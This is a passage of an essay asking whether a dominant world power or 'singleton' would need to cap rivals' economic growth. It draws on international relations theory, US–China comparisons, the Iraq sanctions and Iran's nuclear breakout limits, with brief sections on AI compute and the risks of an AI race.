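The United States also had an economy several times the size of West Germany's, so it could let West Germany grow considerably faster and still remain much stronger. France's economy was close in size to West Germany's, so France had far more reason to want a say in what happened to German steel.

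### How far wealth converts into power

The Treasury treated heavy industry and military power as almost the same thing. David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that power is not very fungible, meaning that one kind converts poorly into another. No political resource can be exchanged as widely as money can in a market, so a country's power depends on whom it wants to influence and what it wants them to do. For example, when North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the American fighters in South Korea were equipped for nuclear bombs and could not help.

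Robert Art replied in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996) that military power is more useful outside war than this suggests. A country can link its protection to unrelated demands, as when it asks an ally for help with its currency. Force also has indirect effects. American protection made it easier for Western European countries to integrate their economies, because they had less reason to fear that their neighbours would gain more than they did.

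Baldwin and Art argued mainly about turning force into other kinds of influence. The case for a growth cap depends on turning wealth into force, and their views on that are closer. Art ranked wealth among the most versatile assets a country can have, and Baldwin used money as his standard for fungibility.

Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross measures such as total output exaggerate the strength of large, poor countries, which have to spend most of what they produce on feeding, policing and administering their own people. China had a larger economy than Britain in 1839 but lost the First Opium War. To roughly measure what is left over, Beckley multiplies total output by output per person. He finds that he can identify the winners of wars and disputes over the past two centuries more accurately this way than with the usual gross measures.

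Beckley measures a country's power as Y²/P, where Y is its output and P is its population. By this measure, a country that doubles its output by doubling its population becomes twice as powerful, while one that doubles its output with the same population becomes four times as powerful. Growth in income per person, which people want most, therefore also adds most to power, and this makes it harder for a singleton to ignore its rivals' wealth.

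Converting industry to war production also takes time, even for a country with the right factories. Germany raised its military spending from about 1 percent of national income in 1933 to about 20 percent in 1938. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, but the plant did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. An inspector would have had years to notice either buildup, so German rearmament before 1939 is better evidence that the victors of the First World War failed to act than that they lacked warning.

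### Converting money into AI capability

Money can buy AI capability faster than this if somebody will sell the chips. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. The next year it installed about 100,000 Nvidia chips in a building in Memphis in 122 days, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, a model close to the best of its time. But xAI bought chips that other companies had spent decades learning to make, and hired people other laboratories had trained.

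A buyer has to wait much longer if no one will sell to it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. A newcomer would also need machines from ASML and engineers who could run them. This is why oil wealth did not make Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates independent AI powers, and both had to ask the American government for permission to import the best chips.

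Skilled staff are also scarce. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each after its Llama 4 models disappointed users, even though it already had one of the largest stocks of AI chips. If chips and staff are both necessary, extra money helps only until one of them runs out. A singleton could then monitor the scarce input without limiting general wealth, much as the shoguns could ignore their lords' savings as long as nobody would sell the lords modern rifles.

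The scarce input can change, however. As AI systems take over more of the research, a rival with plenty of chips needs fewer skilled people and can build a capable system sooner after buying the chips.

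## Whether the United States must suppress a rising China

The Allies could limit German industry because they had occupied the country. The United States never had such power over China, its most likely challenger after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. For about the next 25 years, the United States mostly helped the Chinese economy grow. It supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American companies built factories in China and trained local suppliers.

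The table compares the two countries, using World Bank figures for output at market exchange rates and estimates of military spending by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments.

| Year | China's output as a share of America's | American military spending as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6% | about 30 |
| 2014 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 2021 | about 75% | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 64% | 3.2 |

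The American lead over China in military spending shrank by almost 90%, mostly before 2014, and the two countries did not go to war. International relations theorists disagree about whether the United States was wise to let its lead shrink.

### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski set out the best-known reason to fear a rising power in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). He thought a country's power came mainly from its own industrialisation. Countries industrialise at different times, so a large latecomer can grow faster than the dominant country and eventually catch up. By then the dominant country has arranged alliances, borders and trade rules to suit itself. If the latecomer is dissatisfied with them, war becomes likely as the two approach equal power. Balance-of-power theory instead predicts that equal power will keep the peace, as Williams notes in *The Balance of Power and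 War*.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They used four exceptionally deadly wars since 1860 with great powers on both sides: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They measured power by gross national product and divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of about two decades. This produced 20 cases, each a pair of the strongest few countries in one period. In four cases the two countries were unequal, and in six they were roughly equal but neither was overtaking the other. None of these ten cases led to war. In the other ten, one country was overtaking the other, and five of those led to war.

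The pattern is striking, but the sample is very small. The study covered only four wars, so at least two of the five fighting pairs came from the same war and weren't independent. And half of the overtakings were peaceful.

The theory holds that an overtaking is peaceful when the challenger is satisfied with the existing order. The United States, for example, had little quarrel with the order Britain had built when it overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. But in a review in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), the political scientist Jack Levy points out that researchers rarely include satisfaction in their tests. Some have tried to infer it from a country's alliances or borrowing costs, but they haven't agreed on a measure. Unless researchers measure satisfaction before the outcome is known, they can use it to explain away any case.

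Levy adds that researchers have not settled whether these wars start before or after the challenger catches up. Organski thought the challenger attacked before it had caught up, though he admitted that doing so would be foolish. *The War Ledger* found that it attacked afterwards, and later work again placed the danger of war before the challenger overtakes.

The choice of measure matters even more for China. Researchers in this tradition say that parity begins when the challenger has 80 percent of the dominant country's power. China has never reached that threshold when output is measured at market exchange rates. Adjusted for its lower prices, the Chinese economy passed the American one in the mid-2010s and is now about 30 percent larger. China had only about a tenth of American power in 2024 by Beckley's measure (output squared, divided by population). The dangerous period may therefore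 be well under way or decades off.

*Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) rejects most of power transition theory. It finds that transitions are rare, usually peaceful and more often the result of wars than the cause. Washington Monthly (2016) draws the same conclusion from data Lebow later assembled on 94 wars since 1648 with a great or rising power on each side. The two world wars fit this conclusion well, since they did much to make the United States dominant.

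Other studies are more favorable to the theory. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama (1988) repeated the test with all the great powers and a broader measure of power, and still found that overtakings helped to predict war. Lemke (2002) found that parity and dissatisfaction also go together with war among smaller countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and South America, though the strength of the link varies by region. Overtakings therefore seem to make war somewhat more likely, but far from certain.

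Someone who accepts the theory need not favour a growth cap. Williams summarises its advice to the dominant country as staying well ahead while offering a rising power concessions in proportion to its growth, to reduce its dissatisfaction. Organski and Kugler also found that great powers defeated in major wars returned to their earlier growth path within about 15 to 20 years, which they called the phoenix factor. If losing a world war held a country back for less than a generation, a singleton would have to keep suppressing a rival to restrain it.

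### How a leader helps others catch up

Hegemonic stability theory explains why a leader's advantages spread even if nobody steals them. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy by keeping its markets open to imports, lending abroad when trade fell and rescuing banks in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was not yet willing to.

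After 1945 the United States opened its markets to Western Europe and Japan, lent them money and protected them, so they could buy American machines, copy American methods and spend less on their own armies. This increased American influence, but it also helped other economies grow faster than the American one.

Robert Gilpin gave a general account of how dominant states decline in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A dominant state pays more and more to defend its position, while its technology and methods spread to countries that don't bear those costs. It can raise more revenue or give up some commitments, but Gilpin thought the most tempting response was to attack the challenger while the dominant state was still stronger.

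This is awkward for a minimal singleton, because its few functions would help rivals. If it reliably prevented war, its subjects could put the money they now spend on armies into factories and laboratories. If it also kept trade open, the technology in those factories would spread.

Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that an international order can outlast the dominance of the country that built it. A dominant country may be needed to set up institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, but their members have reasons to keep them afterwards. The institutions give members better information about one another and make it easier to negotiate and to notice cheating. Maintaining an institution is also easier than creating one.

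If Keohane is right, a leading country could let its lead shrink without losing the rules it cared about. But a singleton must also be able to overrule a powerful member that no longer finds the rules useful. This would be easier if the singleton were itself an institution, such as a world federation. No member country would then have to stay ahead of the rest, as long as the federation could tax them all and kept stronger forces than any coalition of members.

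### Why a promise not to use future strength is hard to believe

Gilpin's tempting response raises the question of why two countries would fight when a deal would spare both of them the damage of war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one answer, the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely want a deal today, but it can't credibly promise to keep the deal once it is stronger.

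Suppose a leader and a rising state share 100 units of benefit, such as territory and trade, in each of two periods. Each side loses 10 units in a war, and the winner gets all the benefit from then on. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a war in the first period but a 30 percent chance in the second.

If the leader attacks now, it can expect 150 (80 percent of 200, minus 10), and the rising state can expect 30. Peace would leave 200 to share, so both would prefer a deal that gave the leader 160 and the rising state 40.

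But in the second period, the rising state could expect 60 from a war (70 percent of 100, minus 10) and would accept no less in peace, leaving the leader at most 40. Even if the leader took all 100 units in the first period, its total would be 140, less than the 150 it could expect from attacking immediately. The rising state would be willing to promise to take only 40 later, but it would have no reason to keep that promise. So the leader attacks, even though both sides fully understand the situation and the war leaves both worse off.

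A growth cap could prevent this war. If the cap kept the leader's later chance of winning at 50 percent, the rising state could insist on only 40 in the second period, and the leader could get 160 by waiting. The rising state could expect only 30 from war now, so it should accept the cap if the alternative is an attack. The strongest argument for a cap is that it replaces a promise nobody would believe with a limit on strength.

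There are other remedies besides the cap. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 20 instead of 10, the leader would expect 140 from attacking and could get up to 150 by waiting, even with no limit on the rising state's growth. A slower shift in power would also help. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts make bargains collapse, because the declining side loses more by waiting than it saves by avoiding war.

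German leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1914. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued that if war had to come, it should come before Russia finished around 1917. Levy distinguishes such preventive wars from attacks by the rising power. A patient challenger has good reason to wait until it is stronger, so the declining state may be the more dangerous one during a transition.

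A singleton could solve the commitment problem between its subjects by punishing whoever broke an agreement. But no higher authority can enforce the singleton's own agreements with them. A rival can't prove that it will stay obedient once it is stronger, and if it accepts a cap, it has no proof that the singleton won't demand more later.

### Mearsheimer's case for slowing China

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks that great powers will compete even if all they want is to survive. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he argued that no authority protects states from one another and no state can be sure what the others intend. The safest course for a state is therefore to dominate its own region and stop other states from dominating theirs. Because wealth can be turned into military power, he expected a rich China to try to push the United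 States out of Asia. He concluded that the United States should do what it could to slow Chinese growth.

By the 2014 edition of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, John Mearsheimer had come to doubt that the United States could slow China's growth. He saw no practical way to do it without also damaging the American economy, and he thought China's nuclear weapons ruled out a preventive war. He preferred to contain China with a military alliance of its neighbours. In a 2021 essay, *The Inevitable Rivalry*, he argued that the United States should have restricted trade and technology much earlier, while China was still weak.

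If a dominant power must suppress rising rivals, it has to decide on a cap before it has much evidence that a rival is dangerous. In 1991 China produced 6 percent as much as the United States, and many other countries could have seemed like possible challengers. Japan's economy was then about nine times the size of China's, and many Americans worried more about Japan. A singleton that wanted to cap growth early, while it was still easy, would often cap the wrong country or have to cap them all.

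### Monteiro's case for accommodation

Nuno Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He asks when states turn latent power, such as wealth, into military power. A dominant state can use its military to change the regional order in its favour (offensive dominance) or defend the existing order (defensive dominance), or it can disengage militarily. It must also choose whether to contain or accommodate the economic growth of other major powers. He recommends that the United States combine defensive dominance with growth accommodation, which he calls "defensive accommodation".

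His argument depends on nuclear weapons. In a world without them, a state can be safe only if it or its allies match the strongest power, so a large imbalance doesn't last. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion by a much stronger one and gains little safety from matching its conventional forces. But if the stronger power blocks its growth, the weaker state has to worry about its long-term survival, which gives it a reason to arm. A growth cap could therefore create the military challenge it was meant to prevent.

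In a summary of his book, Monteiro (2013) offers China as his main evidence. He writes that the United States had accommodated China's growth, that China's fairly small nuclear arsenal kept it safe, and that China had not entered a global arms race. He accepts that accommodation might eventually cause the United States to lose its place as the largest economy.

The strategy also isn't peaceful. Small countries without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector have a strong reason to build them in secret, and the dominant power has a strong reason to attack first. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 14 of the 24 years after the Cold War. In his account, the United States can let large powers grow only while it polices the weapons small ones build.

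In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), Beckley challenges this argument. He says that a state's ambitions usually grow with its resources, and that China is openly dissatisfied, wanting control of Taiwan and of disputed islands and an end to the American alliances along its coast. He adds that if nuclear weapons make a major war unthinkable, they may also make a short conventional war look safe. Stuenkel (2014) doubts that Chinese nationalists would tolerate American destroyers a few miles offshore once China's economy was much larger than America's.

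Beckley also notes that China had spent about 2 percent of its output on defence for decades, yet its defence budget rose 170 percent in ten years because its economy was growing so fast. A country that spends a fixed share of a growing economy on defence can greatly increase its military power without ever deciding to militarise.

Christopher Layne, another of the reviewers, thinks the theory contradicts itself. If nuclear weapons keep China safe, they should do so even under American containment, and China would have no need to arm. Monteiro answers that a nuclear arsenal prevents conquest but doesn't stop a slow economic decline that could eventually leave the country unable to defend itself. This answer works, but it means that nuclear weapons provide less complete safety than it first seemed.

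Monteiro's reply to Beckley is mostly about what counts as a challenge. He agrees that China is building up its forces in East Asia, but argues that the world will have a single great power until another state can sustain military operations far from home. By this definition, the United States could withdraw from East Asia altogether and still be the only great power.

### What China has done since

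The years since 2014 have given mixed support to both sides. The United States moved towards containment in 2018, when it imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods, and it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. If containment makes a rising power arm, Chinese defence budgets should have started growing faster. In fact, the official budget grew by more than 10 percent in most years up to 2015 and has grown by roughly 7 percent a year since. (The economy also slowed, so the military's share of output has hardly changed.)

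China's nuclear forces fit Monteiro's prediction better. SIPRI estimated that China had about 260 warheads in 2015 and about 600 in early 2025, and most of the increase came after 2018. Chinese leaders may have decided that a small arsenal no longer guaranteed their safety against a more hostile United States. They may also have wanted to be free to act against Taiwan, and we can't infer from warhead counts which motive led to the buildup.

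Comparisons of military spending are uncertain too, because Chinese soldiers and shipyard workers earn much less than American ones. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put China's true military spending at $711 billion in 2022, more than twice SIPRI's figure. By her estimate, the American lead would be quite small, and smaller still near China, because the United States spreads its forces around the world.

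Monteiro seems to have been right that a dominant power can keep its global lead for decades while letting a rival's economy grow tenfold relative to its own. But the United States has lost much of its freedom to act near China, which a leading state can tolerate but a singleton could not.

### AI and the fear of sudden shifts in power

AI could weaken the two things that have made accommodation fairly safe: slow economic change and the security that nuclear weapons provide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would revive the old fear of being overtaken. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, one country might gain a decisive strategic advantage far faster than China industrialised. Powell's work suggests that such a shift would be especially hard to bargain over.

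The balance would also be harder to judge, because inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could each conclude it was ahead, or that one could enter a crisis unaware that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

Some analysts think advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon doubts this because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Monteiro's theory depends on who is right. He allowed that new technology might make nuclear weapons obsolete. If that happened, a rising state could no longer rely on them for its survival and would have to match the leader's forces again, which would give the leader more reason to fear its growth.

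Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that the fear would lead to a preventive war. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving very fast. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

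They recommend that the United States put AI safety ahead of winning, and they see little sign that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right about China, an American attempt to suppress it could start the very competition the United States was trying to win. Monteiro made the same argument about economic growth.

### Where the comparison with a singleton fails

The United States has never been able to inspect Chinese laboratories or shipyards freely, so it has to guess what China will do with its wealth. This is partly why the commitment problem is severe. A singleton that could inspect everywhere would not have to rely on a rival's promise not to build weapons. It could enforce capability thresholds instead, so in this respect it needs a growth cap less than the United States does.

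But a singleton has much more to lose than a leading state does. Britain gave up first place to the United States and remained a rich, independent country. A singleton's lead also has to be permanent, whereas theories of international relations treat a lead of several decades as durable, and Monteiro claimed no more than that for his strategy.

In Monteiro's theory, accommodation also works because the rising state has weapons that the leader can't neutralise. China can tolerate American dominance because it doesn't have to trust the United States with its survival. A singleton couldn't allow any subject such a deterrent, since it could never overrule a subject that could destroy it. Its subjects would be more like the small states in Monteiro's theory than like China. They couldn't defend themselves or turn to another power, and they would have good reason to arm in secret.

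## Sanctions on Iraq and enrichment limits in Iran

Iraq and Iran were both weaker than the United States, which suspected them of seeking nuclear weapons. From 1990 to 2003, the UN Security Council restricted almost the whole Iraqi economy, which worked much like a growth cap. In 2015 the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China made a deal with Iran that set capability thresholds instead. It limited Iran's nuclear programme, above all uranium enrichment, and lifted many restrictions on the rest of its economy.

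### An embargo on almost everything

The Security Council imposed the embargo in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In the Democracy Now! interview *Invisible War*, the philosopher Joy Gordon explains that it stopped nearly all imports and exports. It exempted medicine and food "in humanitarian circumstances", but nobody defined that phrase. A short war drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, but the Council kept the embargo and would lift it only if Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

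Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food and paid for it with oil. In 1995 the Council offered to let it sell oil again to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods, under a programme known as oil-for-food. Negotiations with Saddam Hussein's government were slow, and the first supplies arrived only in 1997. Iraq eventually sold about $64 billion worth of oil under the programme. Buyers paid into a UN account, and more than a quarter of the money went to victims of the invasion and to UN costs.

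Iraq could choose its suppliers, but a committee of the Security Council had to approve almost every contract, and any member could put one on hold. According to MERIP's *The Enduring Lessons of the Iraq Sanctions* (2020), only the United States and Britain did this after the mid-1990s, and the United States placed 90 to 95 percent of the holds. By 2002, holds were blocking about $5 billion of goods.

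The usual reason was that the goods were "dual-use", meaning they had both civilian and military uses. Institute for Public Accuracy's *Sanctions Lesson from Iraq for Iran and Gaza* gives some of Gordon's examples. At various times the United States blocked plywood, glue, salt and shoe leather because they would help Iraqi industry. It blocked child vaccines and equipment for making yogurt and cheese because Iraq might use them to make biological weapons. Times Higher Education's *Invisible War*, a review of Gordon's book, adds that the United States stopped millions of dollars' worth of ambulances because they contained vacuum flasks, which could keep biological agents cool. Vacuum flasks were nonetheless on sale in Baghdad, where the reviewer saw shop windows full of them in 2002.

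These decisions follow from the rule, though each looks absurd on its own. Denying a rival anything that might help it build weapons has no obvious limit, as the Allies found with German ammonia. In May 2002 the Council reversed the presumption, letting Iraq import civilian goods without review unless they were on a Goods Review List of about 300 pages. This was much closer to a threshold, but the United States invaded ten months later, leaving little time to see how well it worked.

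### The economic losses and the dispute over child deaths

Iraq's annual output fell from $66 billion to $11 billion, according to Commonweal's *Sanctioning Death in Iraq*. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) reports a similar fall per person, from around $3,500 to under $700. These dollar figures are rough because Iraq's currency had collapsed. The embargo did not cause the whole loss, since bombing in 1991 had wrecked power stations, bridges, factories and water treatment plants, but it then made them very hard to repair.

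The number of children who died as a result is much less certain. A small survey in Baghdad in 1995, with interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government, led researchers to estimate 567,000 child deaths. When one of them returned with outside interviewers, many mothers did not confirm the deaths they had reported. In 1999 Unicef carried out a far larger survey, again with government staff in the areas Hussein controlled. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (2000), a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet*, used this survey to estimate that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 to 131 per thousand births. Unicef's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

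Later surveys contradicted this. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 results with three large surveys made after Hussein's fall. In all three, estimated child mortality in the late 1990s was around 40 per thousand births, after only a slight increase between 1990 and 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government rigged the 1999 survey to get the embargo lifted, either by pressing the interviewers or by changing the data afterwards.

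This also affects estimates of total deaths. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* compares an estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra child deaths between 1991 and 1998 with one of no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. The higher estimate relied on the 1999 survey, so the lower one is easier to believe.

The embargo was still very harsh. Dyson and Cetorelli say it greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, though they suggest that rationing and smuggling softened its effects. Anyone who imposes a growth cap could face similar manipulation, because a ruler under a cap gains from making his people's suffering look worse, and perhaps from letting it get worse, while outsiders have to rely on his officials to measure it.

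### What happened to Iraq's weapons

Iraq did lose its weapons. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had missed. They dismantled it and destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had also made biological weapons, and inspectors destroyed its main factory for them the following year.

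The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and didn't return for almost four years. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of experts, searched the country and found no significant stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had steadily lost the ability to restart it, but that Hussein had wanted to revive his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended.

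Inspectors carried out most of the weapons destruction, but a defender of the embargo can argue that Hussein let them in only because he wanted it lifted. The embargo also left him short of money and made specialised parts hard to buy. All of this is plausible, but none of it required blocking ordinary goods such as shoe leather. A ruler also has little reason to cooperate if he expects a cap to stay whatever he does. Hussein's incentive weakened in 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

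The policy then failed in a different way. Iraq had disarmed, but it had earlier hidden so much that few governments believed it, and the United States went to war over weapons that no longer existed.

### The limits on Iran

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, raise the percentage by separating out the heavier atoms. Most of the work comes early because that is when most of the heavier atoms are removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms in total for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium at 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power stations, has 27, uranium at 20 percent has 5, and uranium at 90 percent has little left to remove. A country with a stock of 20 percent uranium has therefore done about nine tenths of the work of making weapons-grade material.

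In the 2013 interim agreement, Iran had already stopped enriching to 20 percent. E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the text of the final deal, set these limits:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at the Natanz plant | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
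| The underground plant at Fordow | no uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Extracting plutonium from spent fuel | none | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | IAEA surveillance | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

In return, the other parties agreed to lift restrictions on Iran's oil sales, banks, shipping and car industry. The United States would also allow imports of Iranian carpets and food. So the deal let Iran grow richer while limiting what it could do with uranium.

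The limits were supposed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time depends on the size of the stockpile, how enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. American negotiators had instructions to secure a breakout time of one year for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The Obama administration estimated that the deal raised breakout time from two or three months to about twelve.

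The centrifuge limit alone roughly accounts for the twelve months. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, estimates that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A centrifuge of the oldest type does at most one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need nearly a year. The other limits stopped Iran from starting with much of that work already done.

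### How much warning is enough

Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's inspections, thought that the required breakout time depended on two things: how long it takes to detect a violation and how long it takes to stop it. A threshold is enough if

breakout time > detection time + time to stop the violation

If Iran broke the rules openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks and its board to act one or two weeks later. If Iran hid the violation, inspectors would have to analyse dust samples from its plants. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations would add at least another month.

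Suppose detection takes three months and other states need six more to stop the violation, by pressure or by force. A state with 5,060 centrifuges and no useful stockpile needs 11.9 months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. That is longer than the nine months needed to detect and stop the violation, so the threshold is enough, and there is no need to limit the state's wealth.

Now suppose that the state uses its wealth to install 1,500 more centrifuges every month while the first ones are running. After t months it has done

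(5,060t + 750t²) / 12

units of work, and it reaches 5,000 after 6.2 months. The other states then need almost three months more to stop it, so the same threshold fails. A stricter limit hardly helps. Even if the state started with no centrifuges at all, it would have enough uranium after 8.9 months.

Critics raised this problem before the deal was signed. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) pointed out that the American estimate assumed Iran would add no centrifuges for a year after expelling the inspectors. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and the negotiators planned to disconnect and store the surplus rather than destroy it.

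The deal addressed this partly by storing the surplus machines under constant IAEA monitoring and watching the production of key parts. In the example, if inspectors noticed within two weeks that the state was removing machines from storage, the other states would have 5.7 months to act, which is nearly enough. Parallel building is therefore a reason to guard the machines and the factories that make them, which a singleton could do without limiting the state's general wealth. But this makes the list of guarded items longer. The deal also required Iran to buy certain goods for its nuclear programme through an approved channel, and if such a list kept growing, it would begin to resemble the one for Iraq.

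It is also hard to agree on how much time is available. Crisis Group estimated that turning enriched uranium into a weapon would take a further 6 to 18 months, which would give other states more time. But this work is easier to hide than enrichment, and a state could do some of it in advance. In Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, Heinonen, the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Middle East scholar Ray Takeyh argued that even a year might be too short, since American agencies could take months to agree that a violation had occurred. The American think tank JINSA (2022) thought a breakout time under two months could make it hard to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively.

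None of these estimates applies to a plant that inspectors don't know about. Heinonen called this a "sneak-out" and considered it the hardest violation to detect. He noted that the Soviet centrifuge programme had gone undetected for years, and that North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant had come as a surprise. A secret plant might take much longer than a declared one to produce enough uranium, but the extra time is of little use if inspectors don't find the plant.

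The limits on Iran were also temporary. In an interview reported by Michigan Public (2015), Obama acknowledged that breakout time would shrink again once restrictions expired after 15 years. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated that it would be about 10 weeks from year 13 and under 3 weeks from year 16, even if Iran fully complied. A singleton could make its limits permanent, but it would still have to tighten them as technology improved. Heinonen cited estimates that Iran's newest centrifuge designs were ten to twenty times as efficient as its oldest, and limits on AI compute would similarly need tightening as algorithms improved.

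### From twelve months to twelve days

The limits worked while both sides kept to the deal. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In January 2019 the American intelligence chief still judged that Iran's breakout time was about a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran began to exceed the limits that year. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent. Colin Kahl, a senior American defence official, told Congress in 2023 that Iran's breakout time was now about 12 days, The Express Tribune (2023) reported.

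The new sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by well over half, and Iran came much closer to a bomb while it was getting poorer. The Arms Control Association thought Iran was breaking the limits mainly to get the sanctions lifted. If so, the broad economic restrictions helped to undo the narrow nuclear ones. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, tested a bomb in 2006. A state can evidently take money from the rest of its economy to pay for a bomb, and a cap on its wealth would have to be extremely low to prevent this.

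On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attacks. AP (2025) reported that this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

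Inspectors have not verified that stock since, although the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks (Reuters, *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says*, 2025). Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, after the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran. Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium because of the damage (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

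Talks in Geneva ended without a deal on 26 February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or how many centrifuges were left.

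That month the two governments reached an initial agreement to end the war. It called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The deal did not last long, and in August Iran said there had been no progress on reviving it, according to Reuters' *Iran says no progress on reviving interim peace deal with US* (2026). In late November, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the two sides were still divided over the uranium. Iran refuses to send it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

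Inspectors visited only one Iranian site in the latest quarter, the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA had planned to inspect the plant the next day and still doesn't know exactly where it is.

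The strikes probably slowed enrichment, because Iran lost most of its known capacity, but they also greatly delayed detection, perhaps indefinitely. If the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived, most of the enrichment work for several bombs is already done, and a small hidden plant could finish it. Nobody outside Iran can now calculate whether the breakout condition holds.

### Rich countries without a bomb

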